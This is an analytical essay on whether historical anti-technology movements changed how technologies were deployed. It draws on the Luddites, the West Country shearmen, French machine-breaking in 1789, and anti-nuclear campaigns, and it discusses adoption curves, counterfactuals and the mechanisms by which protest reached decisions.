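# Which anti-technology movements changed how a technology was deployed

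## What it means to change how a technology is deployed

An anti-technology movement is an organised effort to stop, slow or restrict the use of a technology. In England, textile workers who called themselves Luddites smashed knitting frames and other machinery from 1811, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830. From the 1970s, opponents of nuclear power in Western Europe, North America and Japan marched, went to court and occupied building sites. Campaigners in Europe fought the introduction of genetically modified crops, and in the late 1990s European governments stopped approving new ones. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists worked out how to do them safely.

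Britain had about 250,000 handloom weavers around 1800 but only 7,000 some sixty years later, according to *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (DJangi, 2025). Power looms had largely replaced them. Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, by contrast, never built a nuclear power station. These outcomes alone don't show how much the movements against each technology influenced them. People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence now look to these cases for precedents, so it is worth defining exactly what would count as an effect.

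### Four outcomes

Deployment means putting a technology into actual use, as distinct from inventing or researching it. Recombinant DNA sits at the edge of this definition, because a laboratory technique is in use as soon as someone runs an experiment with it. Opposition can alter deployment in four ways:

- Delay: the technology reaches the same extent of use as it would have without opposition, but later.
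- Lasting reduction: the technology never reaches the extent of use it would have had without opposition.
- Relocation: opposition prevents use in one place, and the technology goes into use in another place instead.
- Changed terms: the technology goes into use, but under rules, designs or bargains that opposition brought about.

One campaign can produce several of these changes, and how we classify them depends on the area we consider. Europe grows about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year and the United States more than 70 million, according to figures in the discussion of *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on protest and technological restraint. This looks like a lasting reduction within Europe, but some of it may be relocation when we consider the whole world, since Europe imports GM produce that farmers elsewhere can grow.

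Changes to the terms on which a machine is used are easy to overlook because the machine is still there afterwards. Hobsbawm (1952) recounts in *The machine breakers* that Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. The pits kept working on the new terms. *Resistance to new technology*, a comparative book on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology, treats resistance as one of the forces that determine the form a technology takes in a given country. If that is right, counting machines will miss much of what opposition does.

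### Why a delay and a lasting reduction look alike early on

The use of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped path. Growth is slow in absolute terms at first, speeds up as each installation makes the next one easier, and then levels off as the room for further use runs out. The standard formula for this path is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - m)))

N(t) is the amount of the technology in use in year t, measured in plants, machines or hectares. K is the ceiling, the level at which use finally settles. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is. With r = 0.3, use grows by about 35 per cent a year while the technology is still rare. The midpoint m is the year when use reaches half of K and growth is fastest. The symbol exp stands for the exponential function.

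Suppose that without opposition a country would end up with K = 100 plants, with r = 0.3 a year and m = 15. We would expect it to have 50 plants in year 15. If opposition delayed everything by five years, the midpoint would move to year 20, and the country would have about 18 plants in year 15. It would also have about 18 plants in year 15 if opposition left the timing alone but cut the ceiling from 100 to 36.5.

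| Year | No opposition | Five-year delay | Ceiling cut to 36.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| 15 | 50 | 18 | 18 |
| 20 | 82 | 50 | 30 |
| 30 | 99 | 95 | 36 |

By year 30, the delayed programme has about 95 plants and has nearly caught up, while the reduced one has stopped at about 36. In year 15, however, an activist or a minister would see the same shortfall in both cases. The earlier record does little to distinguish them, because up to year 10 the programmes differ by only a plant or two, which a late delivery or a bankrupt contractor could explain.

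Long before the midpoint, N(t) is very nearly K · exp(-rm) · exp(rt), so we can estimate the growth rate r and the product K · exp(-rm) from early data, but not the ceiling K and the midpoint m separately. A delay of d years multiplies the early numbers by exp(-rd), and so does cutting the ceiling by the same factor. For a five-year delay at r = 0.3, the factor is about 0.22, so in the first years the delay is almost indistinguishable from a permanent loss of more than three quarters of the programme.

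Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that this difficulty is general by constructing a family of S-curves that coincide exactly until each reaches half its own ceiling. Even perfect data from before that point cannot distinguish a low ceiling from a high one, and noise in real data makes the problem worse. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, shows that a fit using only points from before the midpoint could fail outright or return very wide error ranges. Sandberg and colleagues also find that forecasters tend to place the turning point close to the present. Someone who fits a curve in the middle of a controversy is therefore liable to conclude too soon that the technology is about to level off and that the opposition has achieved a lasting reduction.

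Knowing the ceiling in advance would solve the problem. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) sets the ceiling, K, at total electricity consumption and tracks each generating technology's share of it. But the ceiling for a contested technology is itself in dispute, since nobody can look up how many reactors a country should have ended with.

With long records, researchers can separate late arrival from low use. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They describe each country's path as a common curve shifted sideways (the technology arrived late) and downwards (people use it less intensively). The average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about half as intensively as Western ones. Their model allows for interest groups that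 use politics to limit a technology, but also for scarce credit, missing roads and other obstacles, and it doesn't identify which matters most. A country can therefore adopt a technology decades late, or use it far less than its neighbours do, without any protest movement.

### The counterfactual and rival causes

All four definitions depend on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the movement. The example assumed it, in the table column headed "No opposition". In a real case nobody can observe it, so someone has to estimate it, and most disagreements about a movement's influence are about that estimate.

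*Efficacy of AI Activism* defines the influence of protest as the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. An earlier version of the essay subtracted the probability without protests from 100 per cent, until a reader objected that an event that happened need not have been certain to happen. If a halt to a technology had a 60 per cent chance with protests and a 40 per cent chance without them, the protests added 20 percentage points, whereas the earlier method would have put the figure at 60.

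Even when a movement seems to win quickly, it can be uncertain whether the movement caused the change. In 1995 Shell gave up its plan for disposing of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, within weeks of a boycott called by Greenpeace. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, points out that we cannot rule out in advance that a third party, such as a senior politician, changed the company's mind. He uses the sociologist Charles Tilly's diagram of three overlapping circles: a movement's demands, the effects of its actions, and the effects of outside events. Where all three overlap, the movement got what it wanted through both its own efforts and outside events. Sometimes outside events alone satisfy its demands, and the movement may then take credit for a change it did not cause.

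For technologies the usual rival causes are these:

- Falling demand. The main waves of English machine-breaking coincided with slumps, in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, as Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, notes. Employers short of orders might have bought fewer machines in those years whatever their workers did.
- Rising cost. A utility may cancel a reactor because of protests, because of interest rates, or because protests caused delays on which it then paid interest.
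- Accidents. A reactor accident can turn a government against nuclear power directly, and it can also bring an existing movement new supporters.
- Competing industries. Producers of a rival product may lobby for the same restriction as the protesters, or simply sell something cheaper.
- A technology that did not work, or did not pay. Hobsbawm writes of a "threshold of profit" that most devices cross rather late, so that even committed capitalists often had reason to wait.

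Economics alone can explain much of the variation in how a technology is adopted. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and districts, and compared when adoption began, how fast it spread and where it levelled off. Differences in profitability explained much of the variation in all three. Anyone who attributes late or limited adoption to a protest movement has to show that profitability does not already explain it.

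A movement can help cause a change even when something else also caused it. For example, an accident may change policy only where campaigners have already made the technology a political issue, and their campaign might have failed without the accident. In such a case both were necessary, and we can't sensibly assign a percentage of the result to each.

### Missing cases

Selection bias arises when the cases that reach researchers differ systematically from those that do not. Here it works in two directions.

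Scholars often write about campaigns that were large or that won, but seldom about those that fizzled. *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb's study of what social movements achieve, finds this problem throughout the research on nuclear power. Almost all the comparisons include some or all of the same four countries, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, where the movements were strong. They seldom include countries with weak movements, such as Belgium and Canada, so researchers could hardly test whether a stronger movement achieves more. Most also left out Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where Kolb thinks opponents prevented nuclear power from starting at all. Kolb therefore compares eighteen countries.

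Technologies that were never built are also easy to overlook. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas lists dozens of projects that governments delayed or abandoned, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet computer network, and argues that the true number is probably higher. Unbuilt projects are less memorable than weapons that armies have used, and people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true. Popular movements stopped few of the projects on the list, but a campaign that ended a project early and quietly may have left almost no record.

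Historical archives have the same gap on a smaller scale. In 1791 labourers in Wimbledon, then a rural parish, threatened to burn a farmer's new threshing machine, and the threat is known only because a farming journal printed it. Griffin suspects that recorded cases are a small fraction of the total. If a few muttered words persuaded some farmers not to buy a machine, there may be no record of it.

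The missing failures make movements look more effective than they were, while the missing projects make them look less effective. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Influence, merit and what movements wanted

Whether a movement changed deployment is a separate question from whether the change was good. A campaign that stopped a dangerous reactor may have had the same influence as one that stopped a safe reactor in a country that chose a coal plant instead. Both people who admire a movement and people who think it did harm may exaggerate its effects, since both want it to have mattered. The word "success" blurs the distinction further because, as Giugni observes, members of one movement often disagree about its goals, and many consequences of protest are unintended.

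The label "anti-technology" can also mislead, because many of these movements objected to a particular use or owner of a machine. Between 1778 and 1780, machine-wreckers in Lancashire spared spinning jennies with twenty-four spindles or fewer, which a family could work at home, and destroyed the larger ones that only a factory could use. Hobsbawm adds that printers put up little resistance to power presses after 1815, and that coal hewers accepted new methods that left their own position intact. The Luddites of the East Midlands broke frames, old as well as new, chiefly to force concessions on wages, so the number of frames in use in 1820 is a poor measure of their success.

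### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theories of protest describe how a demonstration or lawsuit could influence a decision. Researchers can use them to decide where to look for evidence, but the theories cannot show that anything happened in a given case. Archives can show who attacked which machines, when, and often what the attackers demanded, subject to the gaps already described.

Researchers can use statistics on many small places, as in a study of English parishes with threshing machines, to compare places under the same laws and in the same years. They can separate cause from correlation if they find an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through it. Comparisons of countries can measure the larger outcome directly. Kolb's "nuclear program deviation", for instance, is the percentage of its intended nuclear capacity that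 a country did not realise. But these comparisons cover few countries, and it is hard to isolate a cause when eighteen countries can differ in more than eighteen ways.

Process tracing follows the chain of decisions from protest to outcome in a single case. It is the best way to rule out rival causes in that case, but it doesn't show how often the same chain would hold elsewhere. Participants' letters, minutes and memoirs show what people knew and argued at the time, though participants may flatter themselves, especially in memoirs. Historians who have all of this material still disagree about causes, and the Sentience Institute, which has done several such case studies, advises against putting much weight on any one of them.

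Collections of cases show the range of what has happened, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens because of how people choose the cases. For example, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* gathers cases in which someone gave up substantial value from a technology because it would harm others, and it finds candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can randomly assign people to read about a peaceful march or a violent one and compare their answers. But experiments measure opinion, usually within minutes, while a decision to build or cancel a power station may come years later and depend on several institutions.

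## How protest can reach a decision about technology

### Technological determinism

A movement can change how people deploy a technology only if those people could have decided otherwise. Technological determinism is a family of views that cast doubt on this. According to the strict versions, technology develops by its own logic and societies adapt to it, so protesters could delay a machine but never prevent its adoption.

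Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes a more exact claim, the technological completion conjecture. If scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, then people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom reasons that neglected capabilities become easier to reach, because instruments and general understanding improve until even a tiny effort is enough, or because researchers arrive at the same capability by another route. The conjecture would be false if some physically possible capability remained out of reach however long people tried, or if people could develop a certain technology but never did, although research in general continued.

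Even if the conjecture is true, protesters could still delay a technology, permanently reduce its use, move it elsewhere or change the terms on which it is deployed. The conjecture concerns capabilities, and Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. A country that knows how to build reactors but builds none is therefore not a counterexample. Funding decisions can hasten or delay a capability, and deployment can vary widely between times and places. The conjecture also sets no date, so a delay of any length would not refute it.

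The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, argues that competition pushes groups to use new technologies. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he responded to the claim by critics of determinism that technology merely opens a door: "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one gains an advantage by adopting it, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Pressure from abroad may therefore undo what campaigners win in one country. Dafoe concludes that people who want to shape history should focus their efforts where this pressure will not cancel them out.

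How much room that leaves depends on the technology. A country that refuses a cheaper crop pays somewhat more for food, but it may be conquered if it refuses firearms. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe called nuclear energy useful but not "crucially useful", and thought the incentives to develop AI were far stronger. The pressure also varies over time. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders speed up adoption to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and more so when competition among states is intense.

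### Three models of influence

Even when a decision is still open, protest has to reach the people who make it. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb distinguishes three models of how movements change policy. In the direct model, a movement's own strength and tactics are enough. In the indirect model, the movement first changes public opinion or wins allies among politicians, who then change the policy. In the joint model, protest works only when political conditions are right.

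Let M be the strength of the movement and O a score for how favourable political conditions are. In the direct model, the effect is proportional to M, so doubling M doubles the effect in any country. In the joint model, the effect is proportional to M × O, so doubling M achieves nothing where O is zero, and a small movement in a favourable country can have more effect than a large one in a less favourable country. In the indirect model, unlike the other two, O depends on earlier protest.

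Comparisons between countries can give a movement too little credit when its protests work indirectly. Suppose that demonstrations split a governing party, and the divided party cancels its reactors. A researcher comparing countries would find that party splits predict cancellations and that the size of the demonstrations adds little to the prediction. The demonstrations would look irrelevant even though they caused the split. Kolb finds that the indirect model fits his eighteen countries better for public opinion and party splits, and that the joint model fits better for political institutions. But he accepts that only research following countries over time could show that protest changed opinion or divided the parties.

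### Political opportunity structure

Researchers call the conditions in the joint model the political opportunity structure, meaning the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for outsiders to influence policy. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) traces the idea to Peter Eisinger's study of American cities in the late 1960s. Eisinger found that riots were most likely in cities whose governments were partly open to ordinary participation. People in very open cities had better ways to press their demands, while authorities in closed cities discouraged or repressed people who tried to press theirs.

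Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, applied the idea to anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. By "structures" he meant processes that change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed during the events we are studying. As Meyer describes the scheme, it has two dimensions:

- Input: a state may be open or closed to demands. Where it is open, movements work through its institutions. Where it is closed, they turn to confrontation.
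- Output: a state may be strong or weak in carrying out policy. A weak state makes larger concessions under pressure, in its procedures or in the policy itself.

A state's openness and strength matter more in combination than separately. A closed, strong state can ignore its opponents and build anyway. A closed, weak state may refuse to change its energy policy but still fail to finish its power stations, because opponents can obstruct them one at a time. In an open, strong state, opponents who persuade the government can expect it to keep its promises.

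Countries are hard to classify by how open their political systems are. Kitschelt links the more militant protest in West Germany and France to their political structures, and contrasts them with Sweden and the United States. Kolb instead adds up scores for six features, including federalism, referendums and judicial review. West Germany scores 8 out of a possible 12, making it one of the most open of the eighteen countries, while Sweden scores 2. The two may disagree partly because federalism and strong courts give outsiders more points of access but also make it harder for a government to carry out its plans. A single index would then count as openness some of what a scheme that rated openness and government capacity separately would count as weakness.

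The larger criticism is that the concept of political opportunity came to cover too much. Meyer repeats a warning he and William Gamson published in 1996 that it might become "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment". Researchers kept adding variables and seldom discarded those that had failed, so the list grew to include allies, rivals, earlier movements, foreign alliances and the prospect of love affairs. The theory can then become circular, because researchers can assume that any movement that grew had an opportunity and search until they find one.

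Tests of political opportunity have given mixed results. Meyer reports that Jeff Goodwin's team searched a hundred books on different movements for four kinds of opportunity, such as divisions within the elite, and found at least one in only 59 of the books. The test was rough, since some of the movements were artistic and the coders often disagreed. In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) found that results for the American civil rights movement changed significantly with how broadly they defined opportunity.

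The size of a demonstration is weak evidence of its influence, because the conditions that help activists mobilise people may also make it harder to influence policy. Meyer found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons reached the widest audience when government policy was most hostile and official routes were closed, which was when they were least likely to get what they wanted. Protest was less visible when presidents welcomed arms-control advocates into the White House.

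Kolb avoids the term because he thinks it has become meaningless. Instead, he names separate conditions and asks which of them each way of influencing policy requires. One recurring condition is elite conflict, meaning open disagreement about the technology among parties, officials, experts or business leaders.

### Disruption

Disruption works by withdrawing something that others depend on. Workers can withdraw their labour, and people with little else to withhold can stop keeping the peace. Opponents of a reactor can occupy the site. A government may ignore protesters, punish them or make concessions. Kolb, following the sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, asks when ignoring or punishing them becomes too risky.

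The disruption has to be large enough to cause a political crisis. Elites must also be divided, so that the protesters have sympathisers whose support the government needs. Finally, electoral support must be unstable, so that ministers fear losing voters whether they ignore the protest or send in the police. Without these conditions, the government is likely to ignore or repress the protest.

Kolb compares West Germany with France. In 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. Police removed them, but several thousand returned within days. The occupation lasted most of the year, until the state government and the contractor agreed to a moratorium. The dispute remained regional until late 1976, when violent clashes at another site, Brokdorf, put nuclear power at the top of the national agenda. Both parties in the governing coalition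 split over it, and the new Green Party began to affect election results. In France, 40,000 to 60,000 people marched on the Creys-Malville reactor in July 1977. That protest also turned violent, but the government did not change its nuclear policy. The Socialists, the protesters' most likely allies, were divided on nuclear power and argued mainly about who would own the industry and profit from it.

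The comparison illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it independently, because Kolb chose countries that his statistical analysis already explained well. His own data also raise some doubt about the condition of unstable electoral support. By his measure, the share of votes that shifted between parties from one election to the next averaged 22.7 per cent in France, the highest of the eighteen countries, and 5.6 per cent in West Germany. He replies that the instability has to arise from the issue itself. That is plausible, but if we can identify the right kind of instability only after seeing who won, the condition is circular in the same way as the concept he rejected.

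### Public preference

The public preference mechanism relies on politicians' wish to keep their seats. Each politician has to balance the policy they prefer against the one that would win the most votes. Policy can change either because politicians anticipate what voters will do and change position first, or because they misjudge voters and lose to someone who takes the more popular position.

A movement that already has public support can use marches and petitions to show politicians how many people care, a tactic researchers call signalling. If most people disagree with the movement, signalling will not help, and campaigners have to change people's minds or change what they think the issue is about. For instance, campaigners might shift a debate about nuclear power from cheap electricity to radioactive waste.

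Kolb gives two conditions. The issue must be salient, meaning important enough to influence many people's votes. Elites must be divided, because voters who dislike a policy have no alternative if every party supports it.

Danish politicians responded to public opinion without waiting for an election. In 1976 the ruling Social Democrats still officially favoured nuclear power. After opinion polls showed strong opposition, the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, declared that Denmark would introduce it only with broad public support, and the government dropped the nuclear part of its energy programme. In Spain the change came through an election, when the Socialists took office in 1982 and imposed a nuclear moratorium. These cases are good evidence that public opinion affected decisions, but weaker evidence that the movements had formed that opinion. Kolb found almost no research on whether the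 movements influenced opinion, though there were signs that the press began to cover nuclear power heavily after large protests.

### Litigation

Movements can also sue. Kolb draws on *The Hollow Hope*, in which Rosenberg (1991) explains why courts seldom bring about social reform. People can sue only over rights and rules that the law recognises. Judges are not fully independent of the politicians who appoint them, and rarely stray far from what the public will accept. Courts also cannot carry out their orders themselves.

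Courts' lack of enforcement power matters much less to a movement that wants to prevent something. A court that orders schools to integrate needs officials to act, perhaps for years and against their voters' wishes, but one that suspends a building permit only needs the contractor to stop. Developers also need every permit a project requires, while opponents may need to find a serious fault in just one. Even a case the opponents eventually lose can take years.

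Because the other constraints remain, Kolb expects litigation to work only where institutions are open and elites are divided. German law required every precaution that current science and technology made necessary, and this vague standard let judges consider whether a reactor was safe enough. France had no atomic energy law, so opponents could challenge little more than licensing procedure, and French courts dismissed or rejected most of their suits. Conflict among elites also mattered in Germany. The courts there turned down every suit while the political parties agreed about nuclear power, but after 1975 court rulings began to contradict one another. The court that suspended work at Brokdorf in 1977 asked how it could determine the public interest when politicians had not defined it clearly.

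Opponents of nuclear reactors rarely won a final victory in court. Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. Kolb reports one later German exception, the Mülheim-Kärlich plant, and argues that litigation mattered mainly because it made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

### Raising the investor's costs

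Kolb limits his theory to changes made through the state, which leaves out boycotts and other action against companies. A movement can also make a technology less profitable to build or harder to sell.

A power station's owners must spend heavily before it earns anything, so they are vulnerable to delay. Suppose a company has borrowed £1 billion at 8 per cent interest to build a plant that is now ready to run. If a lawsuit keeps the plant idle for five years, the debt grows to £1 billion × 1.08⁵, or about £1.47 billion, before the plant sells any electricity. An investor who expects such a delay may decide not to fund a plant at all.

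Kolb describes how this happened in West Germany. Licensing authorities tried to make permits "court-proof" by considering every objection that opponents might raise, and approval took much longer. Stricter safety requirements doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity. He cites an estimate by Bald (1981) that without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements, nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7. The estimate doesn't separate the two causes, and regulators might have tightened some rules even without protest, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the movement.

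Delay can also lead to a lasting reduction in deployment if circumstances change in the meantime. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected. Plants already running stayed open, but utilities could cancel those still waiting for approval. Although these cancellations can be attributed to economics, Kolb argues that the economics were partly the result of protest.

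We would expect this mechanism to work best against private investors who bear the extra cost themselves, and less well where the state pays it or customers have to, but this expectation lacks support so far. Kolb notes that earlier comparative research found no effect from the state's role in the electricity industry.

### Making buyers refuse

A campaign can also make a technology hard to sell even if it remains legal and cheap to produce, as when European supermarkets withdrew genetically modified ingredients. A company then makes the decision, and may give way while the government still supports the technology. Conflict among elites matters less here than whether customers can recognise the product and buy something else.

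Campaigners need far fewer people to change what a shop sells than to win an election. Suppose a shop earns 10 pence on a packet of biscuits, and a modified ingredient would raise that to 11 pence. If more than one in eleven customers stopped buying the biscuits because of the ingredient, the shop would earn less than before. Fewer would be enough if they also did the rest of their shopping elsewhere, and a cautious manager might drop the ingredient just because he suspected they would.

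The seller's calculation changes if the technology saves a lot of money or the alternative is much worse. It also depends on labelling, since shoppers can't refuse an ingredient they don't know is there. Similarly, electricity customers can't easily refuse nuclear power, because it reaches them through the same wires as power from coal plants.

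## Machine-breaking in archives and parish statistics

Few of the workers who broke machines in England and France between the 1760s and the 1830s could vote. They petitioned, but their influence came mainly from disruption and the costs they could impose on owners. Historians know about them mostly from trial records, newspapers, threatening letters and officials' correspondence. Economists have also counted machines and riots parish by parish for the last great English wave, the Swing riots of 1830–1832.

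### Collective bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm argued that workers often broke machines to put pressure on employers, rather than because they objected to the machines themselves. In what he called "collective bargaining by riot", workers destroyed an employer's property, or threatened to, until he improved their pay or conditions. Looms and pit engines made good targets because they were expensive, but rioters also burned cloth, coal and hayricks for the same purpose.

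Machine-breaking suited trades without permanent unions. Weavers and knitters worked at home in scattered villages, where pickets could hardly reach them all, and without strike funds many were tempted to go back to work. Nobody could use a frame once strikers had broken it. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that knitters striking against one firm needed only to stop work, because the firm's workers mostly owned their frames. Most other firms rented frames to their workers and used them to control the workers. Against those firms, he wrote, breaking frames was perhaps the most effective weapon.

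Machine-breaking often improved or protected workers' terms of employment. Weavers in the west of England rioted in 1726–27 over cuts in their rates, and Parliament then approved a collective agreement that gave them much of what they wanted. Miners who smashed machinery and set coal on fire in 1765 won the right to choose their employer when their yearly contract ended. The threat alone could be enough. In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked a leading colliery manager whether owners in the north-east could cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines, and he thought they could not.

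### What the Luddites attacked

The Luddites of the East Midlands bargained in the same way. They made stockings and lace on knitting frames, which English workers had used for about two hundred years. They complained about low piece rates, the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship, payment in goods instead of cash, and "cut-ups", inferior stockings that employers had them make on extra-wide frames.

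Griffin describes how the dispute escalated. In February 1811 knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, took the jack-wires out of the frames without breaking anything and left the wires in churches, to be returned when employers met their demands. The employers did not, and on 11 March a crowd destroyed about sixty frames. A public meeting later that month condemned the attacks but also resolved to put piece rates back up, and for a while most of the knitters were satisfied. That November attackers broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell, destroyed every wide frame and left the standard ones alone. Attackers later broke standard frames too, if the owner paid reduced wages.

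In this first campaign, the Luddites made at least 100 attacks and destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames, or 4 per cent, according to *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005). The destroyed frames were worth between £6,000 and £10,000. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in February 1812, and the courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Smaller waves of frame-breaking continued until early 1817.

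The Yorkshire Luddites did want to get rid of a machine, the shearing frame. It mechanically did the work of croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears. Within a fortnight, the croppers had destroyed most of the frames around Leeds that were not in the largest mills, or frightened the owners into disabling them. The large mills were harder to attack. In April 1812 soldiers helped to defend William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where two Luddites died, and the croppers turned to attacking owners and murdered one. In Lancashire the main target was the power loom, but machine-breaking there was mixed up with food riots and radical politics, so it is hard to say what any one crowd wanted.

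Horn lists short-lived gains in both regions. Knitters in Nottingham won better terms, with higher wages and an end to cut-ups. Croppers in Yorkshire delayed the use of shearing frames, mostly by small owners who had no soldiers to protect them.

### Gig mills and shearing frames in the West Country

Cloth workers in south-west England had fought the same kind of machinery ten years earlier, with more success. Two machines threatened the shearmen, as croppers were called there. The gig mill raised the nap, the cloth's fuzzy surface, and the shearing frame cut it level. When two clothiers in Warminster introduced gig mills in April 1802, their workers went on strike, and the strike spread through Wiltshire. Shearmen burned clothiers' barns and ricks, cut down their trees and set fire to mills. John Jones, who owned a six-storey factory at Staverton, responded by asking for troops and installing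 shearing frames. Attackers broke his windows, but armed guards prevented further damage.

Many other owners gave in. Griffin concludes that for several years only the most determined innovators adopted gig mills and shearing frames. Petitioners in 1816, quoted by Hobsbawm, recalled that "in time of War there was no giggs nor Frames at Trowbridge" and complained that their number was now rising daily. This looks like a delay of about thirteen years. However, the machines returned just as the long war with France ended, and the war itself may have given clothiers reasons to put off investing.

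Hobsbawm offers two reasons why the shearmen held out so long. They were few, highly skilled and well organised, so they kept some control over who could do the work even after an owner bought machines. They also had friends among the small masters, who expected machinery to benefit their larger rivals. Most workers were in a weaker position because owners tended to install machines in good years, when jobs were plentiful and few people objected. By the next slump, the owners had trained new workers to run the machines, and the hand workers were outside the factory and had no labour to withhold.

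Opposition could also delay the same machine longer in one place than in another. Crowds burned the first spinning jennies, hand-powered machines that spun several threads at once, when they appeared around Blackburn and Bolton in the late 1760s. Resistance there soon faded because displaced workers found other jobs in the growing cotton industry. In Somerset, riots in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies out of widespread use until the late 1780s.

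None of this stopped mechanisation in England as a whole. Horn regards the West Country and the city of Leicester as almost the only clear successes of English machine-breakers in industry. In Leicester, an attack in 1787 seems to have kept out mechanised spinning for a generation. The West Country, however, was already losing its woollen trade to Yorkshire, and wool was losing ground to cotton. Resistance may have contributed to the region's decline. If it did, some of the apparent delay in mechanisation was production moving elsewhere. Testing this would require comparing West Country towns that accepted the machines with those that refused them.

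### France in 1789

Horn argues that machine-breaking did more to hold back industry in France than in England, although France had far less of it. On 14 July 1789, the day Parisians stormed the Bastille, several hundred woollen workers forced their way into Rouen's manufacturing suburb, in Normandy, and wrecked cotton machinery. By October, crowds in and around the city had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those that owners had recently bought from Britain or built to English designs.

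In September a crowd in Troyes, in Champagne, killed the mayor, whom placards had accused of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though the ban put at least 800 people out of work. Several leading firms dropped plans to buy machines of the kind Richard Arkwright had developed in England. In 1791 a group of the city's manufacturers told the National Assembly that they had stopped investing in machinery because rioters so often attacked it. They moved into linen and fine hand-woven cottons, and did not invest heavily in machines again until Napoleon's Consulate (1799–1804).

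English owners behaved differently. A crowd destroyed James Hargreaves's first spinning jenny in 1767, and two years later another dismantled more of his machines. He set up again in Nottinghamshire, a county well known for riots. Horn attributes the difference to the support English owners could count on from the state. Between 1793 and 1820 Parliament passed more than sixty acts against collective action by workers, and the army enforced them. French owners faced crowds that had just helped overthrow a government, and local officials who often preferred to keep the peace. By 1815, Horn writes, France was about a generation behind England in technology, and he considers the timing of the riots an important reason.

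Much else happened in France in those years, and the Revolution is the hardest rival cause to separate from machine-breaking because it is part of Horn's own explanation. He argues that machine-breaking frightened French owners so much because they connected it with revolution. Fewer than a third of the people arrested for machine-breaking in Normandy worked in textiles, and farm labourers were the largest single occupation. An encyclopaedia article, *Machine Breaking*, reports that historians attribute the attacks of 1789 more to the general revolutionary mood than to any special hatred of machines. If that is right, owners might have stopped investing even if the crowds had rioted without breaking machines.

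War and shortages explain the later years better. Horn accepts that owners began to mechanise again under the Consulate, when they thought their workers were under control. He says they then faced bad transport, smuggling, unstable markets and a lack of raw materials and skilled workers, and that the war did the most damage. By his account, France had almost no machine-breaking between 1791 and 1814, so most of these troubles were unrelated to machine-breaking. *Machine Breaking* instead describes factories spreading quickly under Napoleon, with riots against machines in several towns. This also counts against Horn's argument, since those owners evidently went ahead despite the riots.

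Lack of capital is also a plausible cause. The manufacturers of Troyes blamed the rioters in a petition for money, so they had a reason to stress damage they were not responsible for. The state also sometimes supported owners. In Normandy the authorities hanged six rioters and aimed cannon at the routes into Rouen, and a 1791 decree provided compensation for victims of machine-breaking. The historian Charles Ballot concluded that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to machinery in France.

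The best evidence for Horn's argument comes from inside France, where the Revolution and the war affected every town. Jacques Sauvade had spent six years setting up a workshop in Saint-Étienne, a metalworking city near Lyon, to make forks and other metal goods with a water-powered rolling mill. On 1 September 1789, fork-makers gathered outside it. Sauvade promised to stop perfecting the workshop until people believed it would provide jobs, and gave two essential cylinders to the mayor for safekeeping. The crowd destroyed the workshop anyway. Sauvade received 1,500 livres in compensation, less than a third of what he had invested, and eventually moved his fork-making to Mirecourt in eastern France, where metalworkers accepted the machines. The trade flourished there well into the nineteenth century but died out around Saint-Étienne, which Horn thinks was the better site.

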